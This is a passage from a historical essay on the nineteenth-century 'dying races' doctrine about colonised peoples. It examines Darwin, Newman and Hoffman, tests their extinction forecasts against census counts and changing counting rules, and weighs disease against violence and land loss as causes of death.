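Lowered fertility under changed conditions is also not natural selection, because in Darwin's account of it nothing competes and no trait spreads. The part of the section that does depend on selection is his remark that a new disease kills many people until it has "weeded out" the most susceptible. This counts against the forecast of extinction. The survivors and their children would withstand the disease better, which is a reason to expect the population to recover.

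### Rats, flies, clover and fern

Darwin ended the section by writing that the extinction of a human race is the same problem as the extinction of the fossil horse. He added that "the New Zealander" compares his own future with that of the native rat, which the European rat had almost exterminated. This is the displacement analogy, which compares a colonised people with native animals or plants driven out by introduced species.

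The best-known version came from Ferdinand von Hochstetter, an Austrian geologist who surveyed parts of New Zealand in 1859. Buck, quoting him, gives it as a Māori saying: just as clover had killed the fern, the European dog had killed the Māori dog, and the *pakeha* (European) rat had destroyed the Māori rat, Europeans would in time supplant the Māori. Another version, popular among naturalists in the 1860s, added that the European fly was driving out the native fly.

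The comparison was persuasive for several reasons. The biology was largely right, since introduced rats, dogs and weeds had spread at the expense of native ones, as any farmer could see. The comparison also offered a single explanation for a confusing set of events. It appealed to naturalists on theoretical grounds, because Darwin had argued in the *Origin* that competition is fiercest between closely related forms, which seek the same food in the same places, and two human races are more closely related than any two species of rat. Above all, the writers attributed it to Māori, so it sounded like an admission by the people who stood to lose rather than propaganda from settlers who wanted land.

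Those reported words are weak evidence. Buck attributed them to despair after the Taranaki war, but this may be wrong, because Hochstetter left New Zealand several months before that war began in 1860. Even so, people who fear losing their country may express that in a striking image without proposing a law of biology. Hochstetter was also not a neutral listener. According to Te Ara, the online encyclopedia of New Zealand, he used three incompatible theories of race in a single chapter of his 1863 book, in which he praised the Māori for their progress in civilisation and predicted their extinction.

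The analogy also leaves out what people did. Settlers brought the clover across the ocean, burned the fern, and sowed clover and grass for their sheep. Māori, unlike the native rat, could learn the newcomers' habits, marry into their families, petition their parliament and get inoculated against typhoid, and they did. By 1922 Buck could joke that his people and the vanished rat "do not appear to belong to the same class of mammal". He added that the native fern was not giving way tamely to the clover, so the Māori seemed to have more in common with the plants.

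Fenton had made the more general objection in his 1859 report, before Wallace's paper or *The Descent of Man* appeared. He said that nobody had properly established the fading of coloured races before white ones as a law of nature, and likened the idea to the legend of the upas tree, which was supposed to poison everything growing near it. He argued that Māori numbers had begun to fall around 1830, when hardly any Europeans were in the country. That date does not rule out European influence, because traders had already been selling muskets to Māori for years. In North America he blamed the destruction of game, drink, disease and war, and noted that native communities were growing where those causes were weak. He offered his own idea, that species have a natural lifespan, only as a possibility, after admitting that he could not fully explain the deaths.

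### Newman's approval

Alfred Newman, a Wellington doctor, showed how easily explaining a people's extinction could turn into approving of it. His paper "A Study of the Causes leading to the Extinction of the Maori" appeared in the colony's main scientific journal when there were still more than 40,000 Māori. Buck dates it to 1881, others to 1882. The same volume included articles on hot springs, crystalline rocks and the bones of the moa, a giant bird that was already extinct.

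Newman gave two reasons for saying that the end of the Māori was hardly a matter for regret. The first was that they were dying quickly and easily, which a doctor who had seen typhoid or tuberculosis had little excuse for saying. The second, in the passage that Buck quotes, was that a superior race was supplanting them. It was a fact that settlers were replacing Māori on the land, but calling the settlers superior was a judgment. Newman needed that judgment to reach his conclusion, because the replacement alone is no reason to feel less regret. By stating the two together, he made the judgment look like an observation too.

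Newman also held that the decline had started before Europeans arrived. The historian John Stenhouse took the title of his study of Newman, *A disappearing race before we came here* (1996), from this claim. Buck wondered whether Europeans who said such things were looking for an excuse. The claim fits badly with the rest of Newman's case, since a people already dying out on its own was not losing a contest with a superior race, but both ideas clear the colonists of blame.

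The Marlborough Times accepted the decline and the forecast as fully as Newman did, but with sadness. In August 1881 it called the latest Māori census one of the saddest documents of the parliamentary session, because it showed "a race of mankind" passing away. Newman's language also shocked Māori and many of his scientific colleagues, so his indifference was not simply the normal attitude of the time.

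### From survival to merit

Natural selection can explain why one group survives better than another in a given environment. The dying races doctrine needed much more than that, starting with the assumption that the environment could not have been different. Darwin wrote that the cultivation of the land would be fatal to "savages", as if farming were a natural condition like climate. But who may farm whose land is a legal question. The Māori also farmed. Darwin had seen them growing potatoes and maize for trade when he visited New Zealand in 1835, and he said so a few pages after claiming that such peoples would not change their habits.

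Doing badly in one environment also does not make a group worse in general. Darwin reported that on some 2,600 miles of African coast, fevers killed a fifth of the white settlers every year and sent another fifth home as invalids, while Africans largely escaped. He treated the climate there as an outside force that "gives its aid to the native race", and did not conclude that Africans were the higher race. Smallpox and measles aided Europeans in the same way in America and the Pacific, but there he and Wallace wrote of the victory of civilisation. Darwin's fossil horse is another example. Horses died out in South America long before Columbus, but when Spaniards brought them back, they multiplied in countless herds on the same plains.

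Darwin also repeated an observation that the theory of superiority could not explain. The essayist Walter Bagehot had noticed that "savages" did not waste away before the Greeks and Romans as they did before modern Europeans, and that no ancient moralist lamented their passing. If a higher civilisation destroyed a lower one by its mere presence, the peoples of Germany should have died out when they met Rome. Darwin called this curious but did not pursue it. Bagehot's observation suggests that the cause was something particular to modern colonisation, such as ocean voyages that carried diseases to isolated peoples, or settlers who came in large numbers and wanted all the land.

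Even if the environment had been unavoidable and the losing group less capable in every way, it would not follow that its destruction was good. Natural selection also produces parasites, and Thomas Huxley, Darwin's friend and defender, argued in *Evolution and Ethics* that nature is too cruel to serve as a moral guide. Wallace and Newman moved from survival to merit by using words like "higher" and "superior", which can mean either better at surviving or simply better. Darwin had seen this danger, and Barta's notes record that he once reminded himself never to say "higher or lower", though he used both words constantly in *The Descent of Man*. Any argument that winning a competition means deserving to win makes the same unsupported inference, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's later use of competition between species to predict what robots will do to humans.

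### How far Darwin was responsible

Darwin's part in the doctrine is still disputed. In 2021 the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes wrote in the journal *Science* that *The Descent of Man* justified empire, colonialism and genocide through the survival of the fittest. Nonzero Newsletter's *The Truth about Darwin* replied that Fuentes had confused explaining an event with excusing it. It argued that Darwin described extinctions without approving of them, just as a historian can explain why a terrorist attack happened without defending the terrorists.

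The newsletter's case rests partly on the chapter's purpose, which was to show that all humans belong to one species. On this view, it would be odd for Darwin to argue that all peoples are equally human and, in the same pages, recommend wiping some of them out. The rest of the case is about his character. His family had campaigned against slavery for two generations, and his grandfather Josiah Wedgwood made the medallion of a chained man asking "Am I not a man and a brother?" Darwin also did not think whatever is natural is good. He told the American botanist Asa Gray that he could not believe a kind God had designed wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive.

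Darwin's other letters and journals support this picture. On the *Beagle* he quarrelled with his captain about slavery. In his published journal of the voyage he traced the troubles in Tasmania to "the infamous conduct of some of our countrymen". In 1861 he wrote to Gray that he wished the North would fight the American Civil War as a crusade against slavery, even if millions of lives were lost. Barta, however, reads that letter as a sign that Darwin was prepared to accept deaths for the sake of progress.

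Barta's criticism differs from Fuentes's. He grants that Darwin had humane ethics and saw unusually clearly how colonisation destroyed peoples through economics, politics and culture as well as violence. But Barta thinks Darwin went wrong by fitting colonialism into a history of civilisation modelled on natural history, which made killings look like a stage in a natural process. Ideologists of conquest later drew on this account, however cautiously Darwin had meant it. Theories of Race similarly finds that "the struggle for existence" and "the survival of the fittest" lent themselves to many justifications of aggression.

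The newsletter's defence deals with the moral verdict on the extinctions, so it does not answer this charge, which is about the claim of what caused them. A writer can make colonists look blameless without approving of anything they did, by leaving out their decisions. Darwin's two accounts of Tasmania show him moving in that direction. In his journal he blamed his countrymen and also compared human varieties to animal species, "the stronger always extirpating the weaker". *The Descent of Man* kept the comparison but reduced his countrymen's infamous conduct to "fighting with the English and with each other".

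The evidence on whether Darwin thought the extinctions were good is more mixed than his defenders allow. *The Descent of Man* never calls them good. But in February 1862 Darwin wrote privately to the clergyman and novelist Charles Kingsley, agreeing with him that higher races would clear away lower ones. He predicted that in five hundred years the Anglo-Saxons would have exterminated whole nations, and remarked on "how much the Human race, viewed as a unit, will have risen in rank". This is only one letter, Kingsley had raised the idea first, and by "rank" Darwin may have meant biological complexity rather than moral worth. Even on that reading, he counted the destruction of nations as a gain for the species and expressed no regret.

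## What the population counts show

Native peoples were declining when Buller and the others said they were, but the decline did not end as they predicted.

| People | Estimates for the time before colonisation | Lowest count | Recent official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 100,000 to 500,000 | About 42,000 (1896) | 932,300 (2025) |
| Native Americans in the United States | 840,000 to 5 million or more | About 237,000 (1900) | 9.7 million (2020) |
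| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | 300,000 to 1 million or more | About 74,000 (1933) | 983,700 (2021) |
| Native Hawaiians | 200,000 to 800,000 | About 38,000 (1900) | 680,000 (2020) |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 3,000 to 8,000; older guesses run to 20,000 | None, by the colonists' reckoning (1876) | 30,000 (2021) |

Scholars reconstructed the early figures. Most of the low figures come from officials who decided for themselves who belonged to each people, while the recent ones come from people describing themselves on a form. The Tasmanian figure for 2021 includes everyone in the state who identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Some of them come from mainland families, and the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre has long argued that others have no Aboriginal ancestors.

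### How large the decline was

Nobody counted these peoples before Europeans arrived. James Cook guessed that there were 100,000 Māori, but Buck objected that Cook had seen only coastal tribes and never explored the west coast of the North Island. Buck compared the old hill forts with the villages near them in 1922, and judged that the earlier population had been at least four times as large and perhaps ten times. He admitted that people had not lived in all the old sites continuously, and added "We shall never know". The demographers Ian Pool and Natalie Jackson, in Te Ara's *Māori population change*, accept barely 100,000 for 1769 and give 70,000 to 90,000 for 1840. Māori numbers fell by somewhat more than half on their figures and by nine-tenths on Buck's highest figure.

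The American estimates are further apart. The government's *Handbook of American Indians* (1906), in an entry reproduced in Access Genealogy's *Indian Population*, put the original population of the United States at 840,000 and that of the whole continent north of Mexico at nearly 1,150,000. The *Handbook* estimated that these figures were within 10 per cent of the truth. Some later scholars have argued for more than 5 million in the United States alone, mainly because they think epidemics killed many people before Europeans recorded any population figures. The Indian population of the United States therefore fell by somewhere between 72 and 95 per cent by 1900, so the claim of decline is true on any of these estimates.

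The nineteenth-century counts are also rough. Buck's table has a governor's figure of 120,000 Māori in 1849 and another official's figure of 60,000 four years later. NZHistory's *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901* calls the population size unclear for the first two-thirds of the century. Fenton's 1858 count was much better, but it relied on returns from local collectors, and he had to estimate the population of Stewart Island and Ruapuke at 200. His 31,667 males and 24,303 females add up to 55,970, but the printed total is 56,049, and later writers have copied both totals.

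### A straight line to zero

Extending the decline between two counts in a straight line gives a date for the predicted extinction. The Māori population fell from 56,049 in 1858 to 42,113 in 1896, a loss of about 367 people a year. At that rate, it would have reached zero around the start of 2011. The 2013 census counted 599,000 Māori, according to the series that Te Ara publishes.

The date also depends heavily on how officials defined Māori. Wikipedia's *1896 New Zealand census* gives the Māori count as 39,854, including 3,503 people of part-Māori descent who lived with their tribes. Another 2,259 part-Māori were "living as Europeans", so officials counted them in the general census. The figure of 42,113 includes these 2,259 people, and without them the line reaches zero in 1989, more than twenty years earlier.

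Choosing different years moves the date even more. A line through Te Ara's figures for 1858 and 1874 reaches zero around 1958, and a line through those for 1874 and 1896 reaches it around 2081. The same figures therefore show that the decline was slowing, from about 560 people a year in the first period to about 230 in the second.

A constant percentage loss each year is as plausible as a straight line. On that assumption, the counts of 1858 and 1896 would imply about 17,000 Māori in 2013, and the number would keep shrinking for centuries. Two counts aren't enough to show which curve is right. Either way, the forecaster has to assume that whatever is killing people or preventing births will continue unchanged.

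By the end of the century there were good reasons to doubt that Māori were dying out. Pool and Jackson write that immunity to the new diseases gradually improved and that the population decline slowed from the late 1870s. In the census figures Buck used, the share of Māori under fifteen rose from 34.1 per cent in 1891 to 37.3 per cent in 1901 and 41.3 per cent in 1916. The population was growing by the later 1890s, as the Māori politician James Carroll had predicted.

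The Māori population began growing before the main health programmes of the early twentieth century, so those programmes can't be the whole explanation for the growth. Even if governments prevented the extinction by providing doctors and clean water, Featherston was wrong, because he had said, as Buller quoted him, that "nothing can save them".

### Growth and changed definitions

Births account for only part of the later increase. Te Ara's series rises from 283,000 Māori in 1981 to 405,000 in 1986, and births alone could not produce a 43 per cent increase in five years. Until then, the census had asked people what fraction of their ancestry was Māori and usually counted those with half or more. In 1986 it asked about ethnic origin and allowed more than one answer. This added many people to the total who had already considered themselves Māori.

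People also change how they identify from one census to the next. Scoop's *Māori Population Estimates* gives official figures showing that the Māori population grew by 20,900 in the year to June 2021. Births minus deaths accounted for 13,150 of that, and the rest was the net effect of migration and of people starting or ceasing to identify as Māori. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) explains that the figure of about 932,000 counts people who identify as Māori rather than everyone of Māori descent. Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026) puts this group at 17.5 per cent of the country's population.

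The American figures have changed even more abruptly. In the 2010 census, 5.2 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their race, alone or with another. In 2020, 9.7 million did, after the Census Bureau redesigned the question and changed how it coded the answers. Only 3.7 million of them gave no other race. The fortyfold rise in the count since 1900 overstates the growth of the Native American population, because enumerators in 1900 decided people's race for them and would have recorded many of the 9.7 million as white or Black.

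But both populations were recovering before the definitions changed. Te Ara's series shows Māori numbers growing sixfold between 1901 and 1981, before the census question changed. For most of that time, Māori women were having about six children each, and far fewer of the children were dying. In the United States, the census count rose from about 237,000 in 1900 to about 343,000 in 1950, while enumerators were still assigning people's race. Self-identification has made the recovery look larger than it was, but the forecast of extinction had failed long before it was introduced.

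### Peoples who were destroyed

A national total can rise even though some of the peoples in it have disappeared. The Beothuk of Newfoundland no longer exist as a people, and the last one known to the colonists, Shanawdithit, died in 1829. The *Handbook* listed whole regions of North America that had lost their original population. It recorded that an epidemic around 1830 "practically exterminated" the Chinookan peoples of the Columbia River, and that Russian traders had nearly done the same to the Aleut. It estimated that California's Indigenous population had fallen from about 250,000 to fewer than 20,000, chiefly because of massacres by miners and settlers.

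Tasmania's Aboriginal population, made up of several nations, fell from thousands to perhaps two hundred within about thirty years of the first British settlement. The survivors' descendants are a people with a continuous history, but most of the nations did not survive as communities, and all of the original languages ceased to be spoken in daily life. Two Māori tribes invaded the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, in 1835 and killed or enslaved the Moriori, whose numbers fell from about 1,700 to 101 by 1862. Officials counted 20 in 1896.

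Even so, each claim that a people was exterminated needs checking. Chinook people still live near the mouth of the Columbia, Aleut people still live on their islands, and hundreds of New Zealanders identify as Moriori. The doctrine predicted something much broader than the destruction of some small peoples. The narrower forecast would have been correct, especially if it had named who would destroy them.

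### Contemporaries who checked the forecast

Officials and scholars began testing the forecast while it was still popular. In November 1877 the U.S. Department of the Interior produced *Are the Indians dying out?*, a 36-page paper with tables, written by Selden N. Clark. In *Population Knowledge and the Practice of Guardianship*, Rowse (2014) places Clark among three critics who attacked the story of the "Dying Indian" in the 1870s, along with Francis Walker, who had run the 1870 census, and Garrick Mallery, an army officer. They had more figures to work with than earlier writers, because the Bureau of Indian Affairs was accumulating reports from its agents on the tribes under their charge.

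Rowse notes that both the Cherokee and Lewis Cass, a politician who supported Indian removal, had already used population figures in the debate over removal in the 1830s. Clark and the others used official counts for a new purpose, to dispute the idea that extinction was coming at all.

The official counts were hard to interpret, because a more accurate count could look like a fall in population. In *The Indian Question* (1878), the army officer Elwell Otis wrote that agents had reported 35,000 Indians in Nevada, Utah and parts of the neighbouring territories, but an actual count found 8,000. The difference came from errors in the agents' reports, not from deaths. The national totals had the same problem. The Indian Office put the population at 334,735 in 1886 and 243,299 a year later. No war or epidemic killed 91,000 Indians in those twelve months, so the office must have changed what or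 how it counted.

Otis noticed that some tribes were growing, which people who predicted extinction often missed. He joked that the Comanche ought to have been wasting away after long contact with Europeans, but "set natural law at defiance". He thought the strong prairie nations were growing and the weak ones shrinking, partly because young men left small tribes to join bigger ones. A small tribe could therefore vanish from an agent's list while many of its people were alive elsewhere.

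But Otis went on to claim that the Indian population had "scarcely decreased" in two and a half centuries. His main argument was that the land could never have fed a much larger population. A hunter was said to need 6,000 acres, and the United States had about 2,300 million acres, enough for almost exactly the 383,000 Indians then estimated to live there.

The calculation depends on the figure of 6,000 acres. The writer J. P. Dunn, in a passage on Access Genealogy, reported that estimates ran from 6,000 acres to 50,000. For the country without Alaska, those estimates give populations from about 321,000 down to 39,000. Dunn also pointed out a more basic problem: almost every tribe grew crops, so a figure for people who lived only by hunting did not apply to them.

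Around 1900, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs repeated Otis's conclusion in an annual report. He rejected the popular theory that Indians were dying out, but also asserted that their population had been "very little diminished" since Columbus. He added that if the United States had treated its Indians as other nations treated theirs, they would probably no longer exist. He thus used his rejection of the theory to praise the government, which had nothing to apologise for if the population had barely fallen.

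The *Handbook* corrected both errors in 1906. It explained that people who saw no decline had usually started counting from the first treaties, when disease, war and removal had already been reducing the population for up to three centuries. This is the strongest objection to Otis, but it doesn't refute his evidence of growing tribes, because a people that had lost most of its members could still be growing.

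Refuting the forecast did not protect Indian land. According to Rowse, the critics' work helped Senator Henry Dawes win support in the 1880s for "allotment", the policy of dividing reservations into private plots. Reformers could argue that since Indians were going to survive, they had to be turned into farmers and citizens. Dippie (1982), in *The Vanishing American*, says that the opposite assumption, that Indians were vanishing, had "the quality of self-fulfilling prophecy". Whatever harm that assumption did, the population counts show that Indians did not vanish.

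*The Red Indian Race*, an article in a New Zealand paper in 1912, said that people had taken the extinction of the American Indians for granted for some fifty years, and that census returns had seemed to support them until 1890. The 1910 census counted 17,430 more Indians outside Alaska than the 1890 census had. The Bureau of the Census' *Indian Population in the United States and Alaska 1910* classed more than half of this population as full-bloods. Dilke's twenty-year forecast of 1868 therefore failed even for the people "of pure blood" to whom he had limited it.

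In New Zealand, forecasts of Māori extinction tended to include dates. According to James Cowan's *The Maori*, Captain Collinson, an army engineer in Auckland, wrote around the middle of the nineteenth century that in fifty years there would "scarcely be one New Zealand native left alive". The 1901 census counted more than 43,000. Buller based his 1884 forecast on an estimate of 30,000, although the official counts of the 1880s were all above 40,000. At the end of the twenty-five years he had predicted, there were over 48,000.

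The clearest test of the doctrine was a prediction by one of its believers. In 1907 Archdeacon Walsh told the Auckland Institute that the Māori race was "already potentially dead", and predicted that the next census would show the population had been shrinking all along. He dismissed earlier signs of growth as counting errors, with some reason. He trusted only the 1906 census, in which trained enumerators had gone from house to house with Māori helpers who knew the district. In 1911 enumerators used the same methods and found 2,113 more people than in 1906.

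The count then dropped by 68 in 1916, when hundreds of Māori soldiers were overseas. In 1921 it was up by 2,975, although the influenza of 1918 had killed more than a thousand Māori. The belief that Māori were dying out changed more slowly than the count. The historian James Belich, in Te Ara's *The dying Māori and Social Darwinism*, dates the belief's decline from about 1914, when the increase had become undeniable. Pool and Jackson find it still common until the 1930s.

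### Hoffman's forecast for Black Americans

The 1890 census counted about 7.5 million Black Americans, more than any earlier census. Yet in 1896 Frederick Hoffman declared, as Aragon quotes him, that their "gradual extinction" was "only a matter of time". He based this on high death rates and on what he took to be inherited traits, above all sexual immorality and a lack of self-sufficiency.

The census showed that Black Americans had more births than deaths, so their population grew despite a high death rate. It counted 8.8 million in 1900 and 9.8 million in 1910, and by 2020 about 47 million people gave Black as their race, alone or with another. Kelly Miller, a Black mathematician at Howard University, published a rebuttal of Hoffman in 1897 that traced the deaths to living conditions. Hoffman's mistake was to treat the death rates of one generation as a permanent property of a race. Lack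 of data can't explain it, because he worked for an insurance company and had more statistics than Buller or Dilke.

By the early twentieth century, American law and custom increasingly counted anybody with known African ancestry as Black, so children of mixed parentage added to the Black population. But officials and writers often treated mixture among Native Americans as a loss. The *Handbook* described the Indian total as inflated because it included people with as little as one sixty-fourth Indian ancestry.

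### How counting rules made peoples disappear

Counting only people of full descent can make a growing people appear to die out, because it excludes every descendant of a marriage with an outsider. Suppose a people has 1,000 members, one in five marries an outsider, and every couple raises two children. The 800 who marry each other form 400 couples and have 800 children. The 200 who marry out form 200 couples and have 400. There are now 1,200 descendants, a rise of 20 per cent, but only 800 "full-bloods", a fall of 20 per cent. If the same thing happens again and all the children of mixed descent also marry outsiders, the next generation has 1,760 people, of whom 640 are "full-bloods".

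The census in Hawaii listed Hawaiians and part-Hawaiians separately. Between 1900 and 1930 the number of Hawaiians fell from about 29,800 to 22,600, while the number of part-Hawaiians rose from 7,900 to 28,200. The two groups together grew by more than a third, but anybody who read only the count of Hawaiians would have seen a dying race.

Australia's 1901 constitution excluded "aboriginal natives" from the official count of the people until voters changed it in 1967. Officials took the phrase to mean people of more than half Aboriginal descent, whom they recorded in separate and often incomplete returns. People with less Aboriginal descent could be included in the general population, where they no longer counted as Aboriginal.

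People could also keep the forecast by changing its meaning. When Walsh gave his lecture in 1907, Maui Pomare, a Māori doctor and the government's chief health officer for Māori, replied that his people were heading for absorption, not extinction. He said that nearly 80 per cent of South Island Māori had some European ancestry, and he expected a new race to come from the mixture. Belich describes a later version in which Māori would survive only as a "golden tinge" on white skins. The ancestry did become mixed, much as Pomare expected, but most of the descendants remained Māori, which no one could have learned from a table of blood fractions.

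The most famous case of extinction by definition is that of Truganini, a Nuenonne woman from Bruny Island, off the south-east coast of Tasmania. She was one of the people Robinson moved to Flinders Island in the 1830s, and she outlived the others at the government's later station near Hobart. When she died in May 1876, colonists announced the death of the last Tasmanian. Two years later the Royal Society of Tasmania had her body dug up, and the colony's museum later put her skeleton on display.

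Other Aboriginal Tasmanians outlived Truganini, who was called the last of them. Sealers had taken Aboriginal women to the islands of Bass Strait, where their children and grandchildren were living as a community when she died. At least one woman of full Tasmanian descent, on Kangaroo Island, probably outlived her too. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island in 1834 and had eleven children, said that both her parents were Aboriginal, and the Tasmanian parliament granted her land.

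Smith died in February 1905. On 16 March, *The Maori Race* (1905), a New Zealand newspaper editorial, repeated that the last Tasmanian had died in 1876 and added that the "last half-caste survivor", almost certainly Smith, had died "a week or two ago". Calling her the last survivor left out all of her children.

New Englanders had been writing such endings for decades. Otis mentioned that Delaware was about to bury its only Indian, and that summer visitors to Nantucket could see the grave of the island's last one. For *Firsting and Lasting* (2010), the historian Jean O'Brien, who is Ojibwe, read more than 600 local histories published by people in Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island between about 1820 and 1880. These histories described English settlers as the first people to do anything that mattered, such as building a house or founding a church, and then named some old man or woman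 as the last Indian of the town.

O'Brien shows how this worked even while Indians were plainly living nearby. The local historians counted people as real Indians only if they were of unmixed descent and lived in the old way. Somebody who had a Black or white grandparent, worked for wages or had moved to the next town did not qualify. The historians treated an Indian who changed as a remnant or as something else entirely, although the English could give up their ancestors' customs and still be English. Their histories reflect what they wanted to believe and are a poor guide to how many Indians there were. In 1861, in the middle of the period O'Brien studied, a Massachusetts state commissioner recorded the names of about 1,600 Indians living in the state.

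## What killed people: disease, violence and loss of land

The doctrine held that nature or progress, rather than the actions of particular people, caused these deaths. Testing that claim takes evidence about how people died, because a population count falls the same way whether the cause is smallpox, gunshot or hunger. The strongest evidence for the claim is that new diseases killed far more people than soldiers did in most colonies, and sometimes reached a village before any colonist did.

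### Virgin-soil epidemics

A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak of a disease in a population with no recent exposure to it. The American historian Alfred Crosby gave the idea its modern form in a 1976 article on the peoples of the Americas. He described populations with "no previous contact with the diseases that strike them" as "immunologically almost defenseless".

People who survive smallpox or measles rarely catch it again, because the immune system responds much faster the second time. Both diseases circulated constantly in early modern Europe, so most people caught them as children, when the infections are often milder and when parents who had already had the disease could nurse them. Where a disease has been absent for decades, almost everybody, adults included, can catch it at the same time, leaving few people well enough to fetch water or bring in the harvest.

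Disease can kill a large share of any people, including Europeans. Smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of the 50,000 inhabitants in a year. Unlike most colonised peoples, the surviving Icelanders kept their land.

Crosby was also largely right about which diseases were new. Smallpox, measles and influenza very probably crossed the Atlantic with Europeans, and smallpox reached the Inca empire before the Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro did. Ancient DNA now shows that other microbes crossed too. A recent review, *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*, describes a mouth bacterium involved in gum disease that had its own lineage in the Americas before 1492. European strains seem to have replaced that lineage after colonisation. The bacterium did not cause the mass deaths, but it passes between people only through close contact,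 so its history shows how thoroughly European microbes spread in the Americas.

Historians often dispute how many people particular epidemics killed. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* sets out the argument of one sceptic, Brooks, that the 1520 smallpox epidemic in central Mexico was a mild outbreak of a kind familiar in Europe. Few historians go that far. But the death toll is open to argument even in this case, the best documented early one, and the tolls of epidemics that nobody recorded are much less certain.

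### Why some peoples lost more than others

Later writers often reduced Crosby's argument to the claim that native peoples had "no immunity". David Jones, a historian of medicine, objected in 2003 that this phrase was ambiguous. It could mean that people lacked antibodies because they had never been exposed to the disease, that they lacked protective genes Europeans had inherited, or that hunger and exhaustion had weakened their immune systems. Only the genetic explanation would put the cause in the people's own constitution, as the dying races doctrine did. Crosby had played down that explanation and stressed malnutrition and the chaos of colonisation.

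There is little evidence that Native Americans were genetically more vulnerable to introduced diseases. When measles first struck isolated Yanomami communities in Venezuela and Brazil in 1968, the geneticist James Neel found many deaths but no sign of an inborn weakness. The immunologist Francis Black later found that the Yanomami and other Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. Smallpox and measles may have reached Europe only in the second or third century, which would leave little time for natural selection to have made Europeans resistant by 1500. However, Black suggested that a virus spreads more dangerously among people whose immune systems are genetically alike, as those of Native Americans tend to be. Jones accepted this as plausible but concluded that the share of deaths due to genes is probably unknowable, because the populations had mixed for five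 centuries before anyone could study them.

Jones's stronger evidence is how unevenly people died. The coast of Peru had 98 per cent fewer people after the conquest than before it, while the highlands had 71 per cent fewer. The Navajo grew steadily in number after Europeans arrived, while the people of the Bahamas died out. Jones attributes such differences mostly to social conditions, but Peru's losses were heavier at low altitude, and many parasites and fevers thrive in warm lowlands regardless of who governs there.

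Hawaii and Samoa make a better comparison, because both are tropical islands settled by related Polynesian peoples. Stephen Kunitz, whose work Jones cites, found that Hawaiians suffered more than Samoans and traced the difference to how Europeans took land. In Fiji in 1875, chiefs ranging from the royal family to local leaders met to hear about a treaty with Britain and took measles home. A hurricane hit the islands the same year. W. Squire, who studied the outbreak, blamed the lack of food and nursing and saw no need to assume any racial weakness.

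Europeans also died in great numbers when conditions were bad enough. Hunger and disease killed 80 per cent of the colonists at Jamestown, Virginia, between 1607 and 1625. Measles killed more than a fifth of the soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and two-fifths during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. Jones uses these cases against Crosby's theory, though the Civil War example partly supports it, since many recruits came from isolated farms and had never had measles. During an epidemic of 1742–43 in colonial South America, deaths in the Spanish town of Córdoba rose in one month to over twelve times the usual number. *Epidemiological and Socioeconomic Disparities in the 1742–1743 Epidemic* finds lower death rates among Indigenous groups than in the towns, though by then these groups had lived with European diseases for generations.

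Most native peoples had high death rates, and even a loss of 71 per cent is appalling. Jones accepts that either a shared biological vulnerability or a shared experience of conquest could account for this. He also points out that a people can shrink by 90 or 95 per cent in a century if deaths exceed births by only 2 or 3 per cent of the population each year. Such a decline doesn't require a great epidemic, but something has to sustain it for a hundred years, and a disease that has become familiar is unlikely to do so.

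He also noticed that the "no immunity" explanation resembles an older one, the New England Puritans' claim that God was clearing the land by plague. Both present the deaths as inevitable and attribute them to something in the victims, either their paganism or their inexperienced immune systems.

### New evidence from Australia and New Mexico

Historians have long argued over whether the smallpox that Tench and Collins saw at Sydney in 1789 came with the British fleet or with fishermen from Makassar, in what is now Indonesia, who visited Australia's north coast. In July 2026, Cody Nitschke and colleagues published simulations of both routes. According to Flinders University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000 Indigenous*, the disease was extremely unlikely to have reached Sydney from the north, even when the researchers made generous assumptions about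 how fast people travelled and how often they met. They estimated between 40,000 and 220,000 deaths, nearly all in Australia's south-east. The figures assume that 60 per cent of those infected died, and the range is wide because nobody knows how many people lived there.

The main difficulty for the British explanation was how the virus survived eight months at sea. Alan Williams, who co-wrote the study, thinks it travelled in dried smallpox scabs. Surgeons carried these for inoculation, which meant deliberately giving a healthy person a mild case. Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak among Indigenous* reports his view that the release may have been an accident, since nobody yet understood how disease worked. But the surgeons brought the scabs because they knew that scabs could pass on smallpox. David Ingrey, an elder of the Dharawal people,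 says that many families suspect a deliberate release. The model, which can trace where an outbreak began, can't show whether the release was intended.

Shane Ingrey, a Dharawal researcher, points out that colonists saw his people fishing on the harbour again within a month or so. Even at the centre of a virgin-soil epidemic, survivors regrouped and lived around Sydney for another century.

The deaths are hard to divide between disease and violence. In *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline*, Williams, Tobler and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 2.4 million more Indigenous Australians died between 1788 and 1861 than would have died without the invasion, with a range of 750,000 to 5 million. They cite research suggesting that colonists may have killed 100,000 people on the frontier, about 4 per cent of the central figure.

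But the 2.4 million comes from subtracting a later population from an estimated earlier one, so it doesn't show how many people died from disease and how many from violence. If Australia had only 300,000 people in 1788, as scholars long believed, the population fell by about 115,000 by 1861, and 100,000 killings would explain most of that, though some of the killings happened after 1861. The share of deaths due to violence therefore depends heavily on the size of the 1788 population, which no one counted at the time.

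Geneticists have also begun to test the claim, which Newman made about the Māori, that a people was already declining before Europeans came. Picuris Pueblo, a Native American nation in New Mexico, started a project that compared genomes from 16 of its ancient inhabitants with those of 13 living members. *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest* reports no evidence of a decline before European arrival. Other peoples may have had a different history, since skeletons from several parts of the Americas show health getting worse in the years before contact.

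### Nightingale's returns

Florence Nightingale, the English nurse and statistician, tried to measure the causes of death while the doctrine was at its height. Sir George Grey had talked to her about the disappearance of native peoples near colonial settlements, and they wondered whether European schooling was harming the children. With the Colonial Office's help, she sent printed forms to schools across the empire. Her *Sanitary Statistics of Native Colonial Schools and Hospitals* (1863) analysed the answers from 143 schools, which together had an average of 9,938 pupils.

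| Colony | Deaths per 1,000 boys a year | Deaths per 1,000 girls a year | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natal | About 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Canada | 12.5 (boys and girls together) | 12.5 (boys and girls together) | 27 |
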